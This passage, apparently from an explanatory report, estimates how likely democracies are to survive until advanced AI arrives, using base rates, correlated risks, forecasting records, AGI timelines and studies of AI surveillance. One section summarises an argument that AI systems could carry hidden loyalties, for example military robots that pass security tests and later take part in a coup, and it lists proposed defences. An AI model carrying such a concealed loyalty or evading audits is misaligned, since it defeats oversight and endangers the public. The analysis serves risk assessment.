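The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades, are a real example. V-Dem counts all five as democracies, but it no longer rates the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada as liberal democracies, although each is within the margin of error of the cutoff. Those three would already fail to meet the terms of an agreement that required every member to keep the liberal rating.

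Allies' risks are probably not independent. They trade with one another, follow one another's politics and can suffer the same financial crisis or war. To see how much this matters, suppose each country's 1 percent risk is half its own and half due to shocks that would end democracy in all five at once. For all five to last 30 years, each must avoid failing on its own and no shared shock may occur. The chance is 0.995^150 × 0.995^30, or about 41 percent. The table compares this with independent risks and with risks that are entirely shared:

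| Relation between the risks | All five remain democracies for 30 years | At least three do | None does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 22% | 89% | 0.1% |
| Half shared | 41% | 84% | 14% |
| Entirely shared | 74% | 74% | 26% |

Shared risk makes it more likely that all five democracies survive, because failures tend to happen together instead of being spread among the countries. It also raises the chance that all five fail, from about one in 800 to one in seven when half the risk is shared.

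Which column matters depends on how the coalition works. If any one member could use the technology to seize power at home or abroad, all five have to remain democracies. If members could jointly cut off a country that turned authoritarian, a majority might be enough. If one country, which at present would be the United States, holds most of the chips and the best models, its chance of remaining a democracy matters more than any of these figures.

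Some evidence suggests that Western democracies are declining together. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies* (2026) reports that six of the ten countries V-Dem newly identified as autocratizing are in Europe and North America, including Italy and the United Kingdom. However, these are declines in quality, and no established Western democracy has broken down. A shared change in experts' rating standards could also explain part of the pattern.

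### What the formula leaves out

The risk of breakdown changes as a country gets older and richer. Treisman's model, as he described it for Good Authority, estimated the yearly risk in the United States at almost 1 in 25 at its 19th-century peak. The risk rose a little during the Great Depression and then fell to less than 1 in 3,000 by 2016. An average rate for the whole period would be much too low for the 1850s and much too high for the 1990s.

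Averages across countries mislead in a similar way. Suppose half the countries in a group have a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and the other half 4.5 percent. About 97 percent of the safer half would last 30 years, but 25 percent of the other half, so about 61 percent of the whole group would. Applying the formula to the group's average risk of 2.3 percent gives only 50 percent.

The formula also assumes that a country already in decline faces the same risk as a healthy one. In recent years, about 3 percent of Western countries have begun a decline each year, and between a quarter and a half of gradual declines end in breakdown. If a quarter do, a healthy democracy has a breakdown risk of about 0.75 percent a year and a 93 percent chance of lasting ten years. A democracy already in decline has only a 50 to 75 percent chance of surviving that decline. These numbers are probably too pessimistic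 for rich, old democracies, because they come mostly from other kinds of countries. But the gap suggests that a government should reassess an ally as soon as a decline begins, even if the ally's label has not changed.

The formula gives the chance that a country never loses its democratic status, but some countries lose it and regain it, so the chance of being a democracy in a given later year is higher. For example, a hypothetical democracy that loses its status at a rate of 1 percent a year, and regains it at 5 percent a year after a loss, has an 86 percent chance of being a democracy in year 30, compared with a 74 percent chance of having been one throughout.

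The higher number may be more useful for most purposes, such as deciding where to build a factory. It is less reassuring when the country has powerful AI, because a few years without democracy could do lasting harm. Aschenbrenner argued that past dictatorships were temporary because they risked coups and rebellions, and that robotic soldiers and police programmed to obey one leader would remove that risk. If he is right, past recovery rates would not apply to a country that lost democracy after acquiring such forces.

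### How well anyone can forecast a breakdown

V-Dem has tried to improve on simple base rates with a forecasting program called V-Forecast. One of its two tools, PART, estimates the chance that a country will drop at least one step on the Regimes of the World (RoW) scale within two years, according to the V-Dem Institute's *V-Forecast* page. Such a drop could be from liberal to electoral democracy, or from electoral to closed autocracy. The other tool, DemSpace, forecasts sharp reductions in six areas of democratic life.

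*Varieties of Forecasts*, the paper that introduced the program, covers 169 countries. Its forecasts combine several statistical models and use data from V-Dem and outside sources. About 4 percent of countries, or roughly seven, drop a step in any two-year period. The abstract reports "good accuracy" in test forecasts.

High accuracy can mean very little for rare events. Someone who predicted that no country would ever drop a step would be right 96 percent of the time but would miss every drop. Even a useful model produces many false alarms. Suppose a model correctly flags 80 percent of the countries that are about to drop and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It would catch five or six of the seven real cases, but it would also flag about 16 countries that didn't drop, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The model would still be worth having, because a flagged country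 would face about six times the average risk.

A two-year forecast also can't answer a question about decades. PART's published forecasts for 2022 and 2023 did not cover 2025, when the United States lost its liberal rating. PART also predicts V-Dem's categories, and a country near a cutoff may change category because of a small change in how experts rate it.

Treisman's longer forecast, for 2000 to 2018, came close on three of his four measures but predicted fewer than half of the failures that V-Dem recorded. It also predicted only the number of failures, and a model can get that number right while being wrong about which countries fail.

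Individual forecasts about the United States have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. The odds Przeworski gave in 2020 against a refusal to respect an election result looked much too confident within months, while Bright Line Watch's experts have tended to overestimate the likelihood of harmful events. Both kinds of forecast could be checked fairly quickly, unlike a claim that American democracy has a 97 percent chance of lasting 30 years.

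Watching one country for ten years would hardly help an observer tell a breakdown risk of 0.1 percent a year from one of 1 percent, because the country would have a 99 percent chance of avoiding a breakdown at the lower risk and a 90 percent chance at the higher one. Following 25 established democracies for ten years would be more informative. If their risks were independent, the chance of seeing no breakdowns would be 78 percent at the lower risk and only 8 percent at the higher one. But advanced AI might already exist by the end of those ten years.

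### When advanced AI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on whether and when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

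The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047. Because these dates assume AGI arrives this century, the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40 percent than 50.

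Developers expect it much sooner. In a statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic said that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Amodei uses the phrase to mean AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. In June 2026 he wrote that such AI was likely if current trends continued for another year or two. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from a forecasting group that models AI progress, moved its dates slightly earlier.

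AI companies have a financial interest in making their products sound momentous, but they also see new systems first. The survey suggests that outside experts may underestimate the pace of progress. The median expert expected that the best AI system at the end of 2026 would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

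These dates can be combined with the yearly risks. Counting from the end of 2026, the chance that a country still has its present status when advanced AI arrives would be:

| Arrival | Basis for the date | Risk of 0.1% a year | Risk of 1% a year | Risk of 2.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Amodei's estimate | over 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 2039 | Experts' 25% date | 99% | 88% | 74% |
| 2050 | Experts' median | 98% | 79% | 57% |
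| 2065 | Experts' 75% date | 96% | 68% | 40% |

If AI developers are right about when the technology will arrive, nearly every country that is a democracy today will still be one at that point. But a coalition would need its members to stay democratic for as long as they held the technology. If a country has a 1 percent risk of ceasing to be a democracy each year, it has a 98 percent chance of still being one in 2028 but only a 72 percent chance of still being one 30 years later.

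The delay in publishing ratings also matters more if powerful AI arrives early. If a government began to dismantle its courts in January 2027, the change would not appear in V-Dem's data until March 2028, and Amodei thinks powerful AI may already exist by then. Policymakers would need to follow court rulings, legislative votes and the use of AI by police and armies as they happen.

### What researchers have measured about AI and political control

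All the calculations so far assume that AI leaves the risk of breakdown unchanged. The best evidence that AI can affect a government's hold on power comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues combined records of local police purchases of facial recognition technology with data on protests. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that it helped suppress protest. Good weather normally brings more people out to protest, but it had a weaker effect in places that had already bought more.

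The companies that won these contracts later developed more new software, for commercial customers as well as the government. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can reinforce each other, which gives less reason to hope that repression will make autocracies fall behind in AI.

The study measures how AI helps an existing autocracy control protest, so it is not direct evidence of how democracies break down. It may be more relevant to how they recover. Large, sustained protests have often helped countries reverse a decline, so a technology that prevents such protests could make democracy harder to restore.

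*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a related study by the same economists, addresses the question more directly. It found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese facial recognition technology, especially in years of unrest, and that the imports coincided with a decline in the quality of their institutions. This is only a correlation, and the decline may have caused the purchases, since a government that is already becoming more repressive has more reason to buy surveillance equipment. Both studies also concern a narrow and fairly old kind of AI, and more capable systems could have larger or different effects.

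### The argument that AI could make coups easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal could stop an attempt. AI that did their jobs would remove this protection.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power over everyone else.

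Nobody has attempted such a coup, so no data can show how likely one is. The argument depends on whether governments would give AI control of weapons without independent checks, whether auditors could find secret loyalties in AI systems, and whether other groups would have AI good enough to resist. To address these points, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers ban the use of their systems for coups, test them for secret loyalties, and share the best ones with several institutions. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier.

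The argument does weaken one reason for confidence in rich democracies. Coups have been rare there, and the usual explanation is partly that professional armies refuse illegal orders. Treisman's estimates depend on this protection continuing. Aschenbrenner relied on it too when he argued that the US government could safely hold superintelligence, but the technology he described could replace the generals he was counting on to refuse.

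A small added risk would matter most for the safest countries. If AI added 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk, a country that started at 0.1 percent would face six times its earlier risk, and its chance of lasting 30 years would fall from 97 to 83 percent. For a country that started at 2.3 percent, the chance would fall from 50 to 43 percent. The half-point figure is invented, but the example shows why a long record of stability is weak evidence about a new source of risk.

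### The argument that AI could strengthen democracies

AI could also lower the risk of breakdown. Amodei thinks AI could protect liberty better than any existing system if the right laws were in place. He proposes giving anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He also suggests training autonomous weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight, so that they could refuse unlawful orders as a good soldier would.

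Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, likewise argues that automating the executive without strengthening the institutions that check it would endanger freedom, but that AI could help legislatures and courts check it. Such help seems plausible for work that they now lack the staff to do. For example, a legislative committee could use AI to read every contract an agency signed. AI would not help if the committee's majority did not want to investigate, which was a large part of the problem in the US Congress in 2025.

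Faster economic growth might also protect democracy. In Treisman's model, each extra percentage point of growth is associated with a 6 to 8 percent lower risk of breakdown. Amodei has suggested that AI could raise growth to between 10 and 20 percent a year. If the model held at such high growth rates, ten extra points of growth would cut the risk by about half. Incomes would also double roughly every seven years, which would lower the risk further.

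That calculation goes far beyond the data, and the past relationship might not hold. Wealth may protect democracy by making rival groups prefer bargaining to fighting, but workers have bargaining power partly because employers and governments need their labor. Amodei warns that AI could bring very rapid growth with extreme inequality and lasting job losses. If most people's work were no longer needed, a country could become much richer while its citizens became less able to defend their place in it.
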